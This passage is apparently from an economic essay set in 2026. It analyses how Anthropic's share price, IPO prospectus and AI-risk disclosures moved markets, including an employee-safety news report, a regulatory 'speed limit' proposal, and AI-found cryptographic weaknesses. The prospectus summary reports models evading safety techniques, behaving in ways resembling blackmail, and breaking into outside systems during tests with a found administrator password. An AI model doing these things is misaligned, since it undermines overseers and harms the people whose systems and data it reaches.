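At 5:45 a.m. New York time on Tuesday 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

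This mattered to investors because a lab cannot earn revenue from a model it is afraid to release. But the report also indicated that both labs had models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

The table gives Anthropic's closing prices from the start of trading to 30 November. They come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026), 东方财富网's *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价* (2026) and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The closes for 20, 23 and 25 November are calculated from the percentage changes in those reports.

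| Date | Close | Raw change | Other news or market moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the $83 offer price | First day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | Global sell-off |
| 23 November | $87.60 | −1.5% | Huang returns, Nvidia rises 30% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | Axios report |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | Nasdaq falls 0.6% |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Nasdaq rises 2.3% |
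| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Amodei's legislative proposal |

Anthropic's shares lost 6.9% over the window [-1,+1] around the Axios report. They also swung widely during trading, which the closing prices don't show. They fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November. AiSeek gives the week's low as $73.85, which must have come on a later day, probably 25 November. If so, the shares rose about 12% from that low by the day's close.

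The timing is consistent with a reaction to the Axios story. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) appeared about an hour and a half later, when the shares had already fallen below the offer price. But the fall may have begun before 5:45, and only early-morning prices could show whether it did.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) described the cause of the fall as unclear, and journalists did not treat the report as the obvious explanation. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that CoreWeave and Nebius were also down about 8% that morning. Doubts about whether labs could release their best models might also hurt these companies, which rent computing power to labs, but their shares had been falling for other reasons.

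Faisal mentions another possible cause, a filing late on Monday that disclosed that Amodei had sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million. The filing and the Axios report both came out between Monday's close and Tuesday's open, so their effects can't be separated using daily prices. But the sale was probably not much of a surprise. The figures imply a price of about $83 a share, which suggests that Amodei sold in the offering itself, and investors already knew that the founders were selling.

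A return of −6.5% was not unusual for Anthropic. Its typical daily move on the five other days in the table, excluding the first, was about 9.5%, measured as the square root of the average squared return. That gives a t-value of −0.7, without adjusting for the market.

### The proposal of 30 November

Amodei published a second essay on the morning of Monday 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require labs to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace the development of frontier models more generally. The Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress in January, which made such a law more likely than it had been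 in September.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a lab could use a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

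Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on Monday and closed 15.9% higher. The rebound had begun on Friday 27 November, before the proposal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq rose only 2.31% that day. Whatever lifted Anthropic by nearly nine points more than the market on Friday could have continued to lift it on Monday, so the price moves don't establish that investors punished the employees' doubts and rewarded their chief executive's call for regulation.

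Based on the other five days, Monday's gain has a t-value of about 2.3. With so few days for comparison, the conventional threshold is about 2.6 rather than 2, so even this large gain is not statistically significant. If the proposal did help, investors may have been relieved that Anthropic's own waiting period was so short, rather than pleased by the principle of a speed limit.

### Marketing, regulatory capture or a costly warning

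Critics have long suspected that such warnings serve the companies that make them. The warnings might be marketing, since a company that calls its technology frighteningly powerful also tells customers that it works. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei "reads as a positioning statement". The warnings might also be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. A large lab can spread the cost of audits over far more revenue than a small one can, and a limit on the pace of progress could protect whoever is ahead.

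The timing of the September essay encouraged suspicion. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's main objection is that executives should not be trusted to decide how the industry is governed, even if their fears, including Amodei's, are genuine.

Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's warnings had drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In his second essay, he answered that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some readers who take the danger seriously thought that essay was too reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found it frustrating that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei would have had little reason to offer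 that reassurance if he only wanted to frighten people.

Another defence is that the warnings were expensive. Chip companies lost several percent of their value on 14 September, but that loss fell on shareholders of companies like Nvidia, and Anthropic might even benefit if weaker demand made chips cheaper. Anthropic would lose only indirectly, for instance if suppliers that also own part of a lab became less willing to finance it. The delayed training is better evidence, because Anthropic bears that cost itself. OpenAI may also have lost value. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% that Monday, which would imply a loss of more than a fifth of OpenAI's value if OpenAI were the only cause. But SoftBank had also just taken out its large loan, which may have contributed to the fall.

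The analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing. That possibility of rivals gaining ground weakens the argument for regulatory capture if the leaders slow down alone, but not if a law binds everyone.

Share prices could help to separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

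| If investors believe that the warning... | Speaker's shares | Rival labs' shares | Chip suppliers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| advertises a powerful product | Rise | Unclear | Rise |
| will bring rules that protect the leaders | Rise | Fall, especially at smaller labs | Fall |
| commits the speaker to slow down alone | Fall | Rise | Fall slightly |
| will bring rules that are costly for every lab | Fall | Fall | Fall |

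The September fall in chip shares counts against the marketing explanation. If investors had read the essay mainly as an advertisement for more powerful AI, they should have expected more demand for chips, but chip suppliers would lose in all the other cases. An expectation that rivals would catch up and Luria's point about spending explain the gains of Alphabet and Meta equally well. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares in September whose prices could have settled the question.

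Anthropic's price rise on 30 November fits the idea that investors expected protective rules, but for the reasons above it is weak evidence. The essay also combined a proposal for everyone with commitments that bound only Anthropic, so a single price change cannot show how investors judged each part.

A better test would use days when a law becomes more or less likely to pass but no lab has made a new statement. If a committee approves a bill like Amodei's and investors think it protects the leading labs, Anthropic's shares should do better than those of smaller listed labs, such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax, provided the rules would apply to those smaller labs. The opposite should happen when a bill fails, and several such votes would be better evidence than one.

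Even a clear result would show only what investors expected the warning to do. It would not show why Amodei gave it, because a sincere warning can raise a company's value if customers trust the company more, and a cynical one can lower it. The cost of restraint would be easier to measure if Anthropic lengthened its 14-day wait on a day with little other news, without proposing anything for its competitors.

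## Anthropic's prospectus and the AI risks that companies state in filings

Amodei could choose what to put in the two essays and when to publish them, but Anthropic had less freedom with the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026. A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the risks that matter to investors, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Going public therefore creates a legal duty to disclose AI dangers, but only those that matter to shareholders.

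### What changes when a lab lists

A company that wants to go public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement contains the prospectus, which must describe the company's material risks in a section on risk factors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares.

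The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A remote catastrophe can therefore be material when an actual incident is not. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion has an expected cost to shareholders of $1.5 billion, far more than a break-in that has already happened and will cost $1 million to clean up.

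After listing, the company repeats its risk factors in an annual report and updates them in quarterly ones. It must also report certain events within days on Form 8-K. Researchers have proposed using that form for AI incidents, but no item on it is specific to AI, and the SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI. The company's managers and lawyers are therefore the first to judge whether an incident is important enough to report.

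Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, the size and price of Anthropic's offering, and the price fell to $73 when investors learned of a danger the prospectus had omitted. The buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or about $11 billion. The company could reduce that sum by proving that other news caused part of the fall, which is one reason event studies are so common in court.

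An extra warning does a company little harm by comparison, so lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. A warning is therefore weak evidence that managers think the danger is likely. The wording still matters, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened.

OpenAI, which is still private, does not have to publish such reports, although it can be liable for fraud when it sells shares privately.

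### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on the morning of 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The length is a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, because many of those pages concern other matters, such as computing contracts, a few large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

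The table lists the main statements about danger reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Ortutay, Mills and Nolan, 2026). It separates events that could happen from those that Anthropic said had already happened.

| Subject | What Anthropic stated | Possible or actual |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Possible |
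| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could do harm on a large scale without human involvement | Possible |
| Internal use | Misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's own code and safety research | Possible |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident | Possible |
| Oversight | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | Actual |
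| Resistance | Models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail | Actual |
| Break-ins | Four Anthropic models entered outside systems without authorisation during tests | Actual |

In these break-ins, as in OpenAI's at Hugging Face, models entered real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. It then collected more login details, changed settings and reached one person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to escape oversight.

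One warning concerned models that Anthropic had not yet built or released. Anthropic stated that AI was contributing so much to its research that progress might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A lab that cannot evaluate a model may have to withhold it and give up the revenue. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing and made this warning more specific. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the new text, Anthropic stated it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for increasingly capable models, and meeting it would trigger further safety requirements.

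A reasonable investor would probably want to know about the fears among employees that Axios reported five days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had acknowledged in the prospectus that there was concern about existential risk even "within our organization", and warned that its safety measures might not keep up with its models. But a general warning about what might happen is less informative than a report of what many employees already believed. Whether Anthropic owed investors more detail would depend on how many employees held that belief when it sold the shares and whether managers had good reason to disagree.

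Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger "quite a lot", with only brief mentions of existential risk. They were using different standards. The warnings are extreme for a company going public, but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor would want to know the probability, but a statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk is equally true at 25% and at 0.01%.

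In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained instead that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else. This is largely because the materiality test concerns what matters to investors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They could therefore defend a safety disclosure even if it lowered the share price.

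Ordinary shareholders also have little power to stop them. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. But Anthropic still needs investors' money. By early November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for this by selling shares.

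### The offer price and the first week

Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The company sold about 956 million shares and existing shareholders sold nearly 24 million. The banks running the sale then used an option to sell another 147 million, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Dina reports that a private placement of $26 billion took the total to $119.5 billion.

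*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) gives the planned range as $70 to $78. Investors had had more than three weeks to read the warnings about blackmail, break-ins and the end of humanity, and they still wanted more shares than the banks had expected. The warnings did not prevent a successful sale, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without them, so they may still have lowered the price.

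An event study needs a price from before the news, and there wasn't one. The planned price range can't replace it, because the range was still blank on 2 November, when both versions of the risk factors were already public. The range could already have reflected any effect of the warnings on demand when it was set.

The offer price also combines at least two unknowns. In a simple model where a disaster would make the shares worthless:

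offer price = value without a disaster × (1 − probability of a disaster)

An investor who ignores the danger and values the shares at $83 would pay the same price as one who sees a 10% chance of disaster and would otherwise value them at about $92, or one who sees a 25% chance and would otherwise value them at about $111. To work out how the risk affected the price, a researcher would have to know what investors expected Anthropic to earn, and investors disagreed about that too.

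Even this model overstates what the price could reveal about the worst case. If AI killed everyone, every other investment would be worthless too, so that risk gives an investor no financial reason to prefer a supermarket chain to Anthropic. The risk of extinction, though the most alarming in the filing, should therefore have little effect on Anthropic's price relative to other companies' prices. The risk of a smaller disaster that bankrupted only Anthropic should have a much larger effect.

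The amendment that warned of accelerated progress also disclosed that Anthropic had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and it gave the total of the company's spending commitments for the first time. If Anthropic had already been listed and its shares had fallen that day, most analysts would probably have blamed the loss rather than the warning.

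Some speculative markets tracked Anthropic's value before it listed. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the company lost about 4% of its value when Bloomberg reported its third-quarter revenue. This figure is a raw price move, and it reflects a reaction to sales figures rather than to danger.

Anthropic's share price changed a lot in the first week of trading, while the risk factors in its prospectus stayed the same. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and rose as high as 39% above it that day, according to *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026). By the close on 25 November they were back almost exactly at the offer price. All of these figures are based on raw prices.

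The offering sold only about 6% of the company, if the $1.5 trillion valuation covers all its shares. When so few shares are available, the most eager buyers set the price, and investors who worry more about the dangers can choose not to buy. The price in the first week may therefore reflect the optimists' view of AI risk more than the average investor's.

### Which incidents appear in filings

Anthropic's prospectus is one document from an unusual company, but statements about AI risk are now common in annual reports. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Their November 2026 study tests whether such statements cover the harm that AI actually does.

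Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used two language models, with human checks, to assign each incident and each risk factor in the filings to one of 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers. This let them check whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

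Filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 of the incidents. In 50% of these cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after the incident. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both times, and in about 5% only afterwards. In the remaining seven cases, the company had dropped an earlier warning.

Coverage varied widely by type of harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of what the study calls social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. Misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, the danger most relevant to Claude Mythos, was among the better-covered types.

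The table shows how the share of incidents that filings missed has changed.

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Vaguer writing may explain some of the great progress that the first two rows appear to show. The study counts an incident as covered if the company mentioned the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. One broad sentence in an annual report can cover dozens of later incidents without helping an investor foresee any of them. Something similar happened with cybersecurity warnings, which were at first associated with later breaches. The association weakened after SEC guidance in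 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

The gap between system failures and social harms is harder to dismiss. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 62% of system failures and 1% of social harms. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this was because companies that disclose many types of risk happen to have more system failures. When they randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year, the figures averaged 54% and 29%. The gap also appears within each of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

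Allmendinger and colleagues think companies most likely leave social harms out of their filings because those harms rarely affect their finances. Someone harmed by a faulty product can sue or stop buying it, whereas disinformation harms the public and rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. The harm then never becomes a financial risk, so the materiality test does not require the company to disclose it. The study examined what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so it can't rule out that some social harms were material and companies left them out anyway.

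Filings are also a poor way to learn about particular events. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already disclosed a type of risk and an incident followed, it usually left the passage unchanged or revised it in ways unrelated to that risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that one of those risks had materialised.

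This is less damning than it sounds, because many of the incidents were tiny compared with the companies involved. Alphabet's shareholders would hardly care about one misleading image in its search results. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic will have to report more than Alphabet does, because AI is its whole business and an incident that would be trivial for Alphabet could matter a great deal to Anthropic's investors. As Anthropic grows, however, it will have to report less about incidents of the same size.

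The test also leaves out harm to other companies' shareholders, such as the losses at CrowdStrike and Tenable after the news about Mythos. Anthropic did have to consider harm that other companies could cause it, and its prospectus warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and new rules that would hurt Anthropic as well.

### Whether earlier disclosure softens the reaction

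Companies would have a reason to say more about AI risks in their filings if doing so protected them later. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and co-authors that found share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Disclosure may not be the cause, because several other things could produce the same result.

Companies that disclose AI risks differ from those that don't. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, Alphabet accounts for 165 of the 307 system failures that filings covered in 2024–26. Because Alphabet is so large, its dominance of the sample would make reactions to disclosed risks small even if disclosure had no effect.

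Timing could have a similar effect. Disclosures of AI risks and the number of AI incidents in the news both rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so investors may have become used to such incidents. The kind of incident matters too, since companies tend to disclose familiar risks, and familiar incidents surprise investors less.

Even if disclosure does cause the smaller reaction, the company may not gain. Suppose an incident would cost a company 5% of its value, and a frank risk factor raises investors' estimate of the chance of one from 10% to 30%. The table shows the effect on the share price, in percentage points of the company's value.

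| | Company stays silent | Company discloses the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on the day of the disclosure | none | 1.0 |
| Fall on the day of the incident | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An event study of the incident would show a smaller reaction for the company that disclosed, but its shareholders lost just as much, because part of their loss came earlier, on a day the study didn't cover. If the incident never happened, the company that disclosed would still have had a 1% fall that the other company avoided, though the fall might have reversed once investors stopped worrying.

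Disclosure saves a company money only if it reduces the cost of the incident itself. That could happen if a warning made lawsuits against it harder to win, or if customers and regulators were more forgiving of a company that had been open with them. It could also happen if writing the risk factor led managers to fix the problem.

A more convincing test would compare incidents at the same company in the same year, some of a type it had disclosed as a risk and some of a type it had not. It would also measure the price reaction to the filing that first disclosed the risk, so that any loss before the incident counted.

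### Whether investors demand extra returns for AI risk

The studies discussed so far measure price changes on particular days. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, examines whether shares that are more exposed to news about AI risk earn higher average returns over time. Investors can avoid most of the damage from one company's misfortune by owning many companies, but this doesn't protect them from a risk that hits many companies at once. They may therefore demand an extra return, called a risk premium, for holding the shares most exposed to that risk.

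Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that mentioned both AI and risk. Their share of the newspaper's coverage rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. A statistical method that groups words which tend to appear together identified 18 topics in these articles, and Shen kept the 14 that clearly concerned AI risk. Matching them to the seven broad categories of the MIT repository produced four daily measures of news, called factors:

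- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

For each company, Shen estimated how strongly its shares responded to unexpected changes in each factor. Only the misinformation factor carried a reliable premium. After adjusting for standard influences such as company size, shares that tended to rise with this factor outperformed shares that tended to fall when it rose by an estimated 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of a second test.

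The largest peaks in the misinformation factor came from news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies, so the premium doesn't show that investors fear misinformation. Shen interprets a rise in the factor as a sign that AI policy has become clearer. On this reading, the shares that earn the premium do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they become more uncertain, so investors want compensation for owning them. Companies with high exposure also invest more, which supports this reading because uncertain rules make large investments riskier.

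The interpretation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. Heavy coverage of a new law can also reflect disputes over its details, in which case more news would accompany more uncertainty. The premium was also present before ChatGPT's release, when several of the policies behind the peaks did not yet exist, although the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

The results reveal little about how investors judge dangerous capabilities. The closest category in the repository, AI system safety and failures, did not produce a usable factor, so Shen could not test it. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and weapons, carried no reliable premium. Investors may still have reacted to such news, because a factor can move individual shares sharply and carry no premium if gains at some companies offset losses at others, as happened in September 2026 when chip shares fell and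 security shares rose.

Shen expected safety failures to carry no risk premium in this period because most of them affected particular systems and users. Anthropic warns that an incident at one lab could harm the whole industry, which is a risk investors would find much harder to diversify away. If investors came to share that view during 2026, a premium for it could have appeared after Shen's data end.

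## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI, November and December 2026

Anthropic had no traded shares when it warned about Claude Mythos, nor did OpenAI when it reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By late November 2026, Anthropic had listed its shares, and its researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The news reached investors in stages over eight days, from a rumour to a signed statement, and Anthropic's share price is available for most of that period.

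Nobody appears to have estimated abnormal returns for these days. The figures are raw price moves, except where roughly adjusted for the market's return.

### From rumour to joint statement

On Saturday 28 November, the Guardian reported that frontier labs were holding back cryptographic findings that could upend the security of the entire internet (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Elon Musk wrote that weekend that a "few people" had told him an AI lab could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). RSA-2048 is a widely used standard whose security depends on how hard it is to split a 617-digit number into its prime factors. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer announced a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and this encouraged the rumours.

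On Monday, Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) cited three people who expected news about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break much of the encryption now in use. Reuters could not determine whether the problem was practical or theoretical.

That evening Anthropic published papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that would, in theory, solve enormous versions of these problems faster than any known method. At the sizes used in the deployed standards, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves much too slow to be a threat.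 The review group calculated that breaking today's versions would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Otto reports that three of the papers helped defenders by strengthening confidence in a slower alternative.

On Wednesday 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. The same day, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards quickly.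 The other signatories were Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. None of the eight companies claimed a discovery in the statement.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

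The table lists these events with the returns of Anthropic and the Nasdaq Composite. Monday's returns come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The later Nasdaq figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

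| Date | News | Anthropic | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 November | Rumours about RSA-2048 | Market closed | Market closed |
| 30 November | Reuters report; lattice papers in the evening | +15.9% | +1.5% |
| 1–2 December | Government and industry statements on the second day | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 3 December | Security, quantum and Bitcoin prices react | +8.3% | +0.3% |
| 4 December | Nvidia's late filing; weak OpenAI revenue | +4.1% | −2.4% |
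| 5 December | Joint statement | Market closed | Market closed |

Friday's figure for Anthropic is the least reliable. It comes from 商业侦探社 (2026), *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？*, a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated.

### Winners and losers on 3 December

Other prices moved most on Thursday 3 December, the first trading day after the government's announcement. The closing prices in the next table come from APA's *US-Börsen gehen uneinheitlich aus dem Handel* (2026), Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026) and 박정민's *뉴욕증시, 혼조세 마감* (2026). The midday prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

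| | Raw change | Measured at |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum (quantum computers) | almost +28% | Close |
| IonQ (quantum computers) | +20% | Close |
| Palo Alto Networks | +14.2% | Close |
| Zscaler | +14.2% | Close |
| CrowdStrike | +13.6% | Close |
| Cloudflare | +13.3% | Close |
| Fortinet | +11.4% | Close |
| Amplify cybersecurity fund | nearly +10% | Close |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | +3.9% | Close |
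| Microsoft | −2% | Close |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | −8.5% | 12:30 p.m. |
| MARA (Bitcoin miner) | −9.5% | Close |
| Strategy (holds Bitcoin) | −13.9% | 12:30 p.m. |

Bitcoin fell to about $52,100 that afternoon, some 13% below Tuesday's close of about $59,600.

The security companies' gains are strongly linked to the news. By 9:50 a.m., twenty minutes after trading opened, Cloudflare was up 13.5% and Palo Alto Networks 13.0%. Nearly all of their gains came between Wednesday's close and the first minutes of Thursday, when most investors could first trade on the warnings. The Amplify fund beat the Nasdaq by more than nine percentage points. If its typical unexplained daily move is 4%, twice the estimate used earlier for a group of security shares, the t-value is still about 2.4.

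These gains also help to explain the similar ones in September after Amodei's first essay, when investors could have been expecting either more demand for protection or a delay in competition from AI. On 3 December nobody had just proposed a slowdown, and other software companies were doing badly. Salesforce, for example, lost 4.9% after a disappointing forecast. Expected demand for protection is therefore the better explanation for the December gains, which makes it a more likely explanation for the September ones too.

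The losses in cryptocurrency are better evidence that investors were pricing danger than anything in the earlier cases, because Bitcoin and Coinbase do not compete with Anthropic, unlike the security companies whose shares fell after news about Mythos. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, and anyone who could forge those signatures could take other people's coins. Elliptic curves are a different branch of mathematics from RSA, and nobody had announced that they were affected or ruled it out.

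The rise in quantum-computing shares is harder to justify. APA attributes it to the call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. But post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, so a bank that adopts it doesn't need to buy a quantum computer. Some investors may have bought shares just because the company's description included the word "quantum". If so, they could also have bought Anthropic because it was in the news.

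### Anthropic's abnormal return

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic closed on Thursday at $119.68, up 7.1% from Wednesday's $111.78. The $119.68 must be a mid-session price, because the article is timestamped 6:01 p.m. UTC (1:01 p.m. in New York), three hours before the market closed.

The true close follows from Friday's trading. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) gives a price of $114.44 at 9:47 a.m. on 4 December, down 5.45% from the previous close:

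previous close = $114.44 / (1 − 0.0545) = $121.04

A close of $121.04 is a gain of 8.3%, which fits the 8% that APA reported after the market closed. The gain from a close of $119.68 would have rounded to 7%.

The market-adjusted return model, with its fixed beta of 1, gives an abnormal return of:

AR = 8.28% − 0.34% = 7.94%

The table shows how much a different beta would change the result on each of the last two days of the week.

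| Assumed beta | Abnormal return, 3 December | Abnormal return, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 11.2% |

The choice of beta hardly changes the abnormal return for Thursday, when the market barely moved. The market fell sharply on Friday, so that day's abnormal return could be 4% or 11%, depending on the beta used.

Anthropic's price history is far too short to choose between these values. Regressing its returns on the Nasdaq's for 25, 27 and 30 November gives a beta of 4.1, and adding 4 December lowers it to 2.4. The first regression also gives an alpha of 5% a day, which would mean that Anthropic's shares normally gain 5% when the market is flat, and no share could sustain that for long.

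This instability is what statistical theory predicts. The standard error of beta is approximately

residual standard deviation / (market standard deviation × √(n − 1))

where n is the number of daily returns. Before Thursday, Anthropic had eight, leaving out the first day's jump from the offer price. Suppose its residuals have a standard deviation of 8% and the market's daily returns one of 1.5%. The standard error of beta is then about 2, so a share with a true beta of 1 would have an estimated beta below −1 or above 3 about one time in three. With the usual 120 days, the standard error would be about 0.5.

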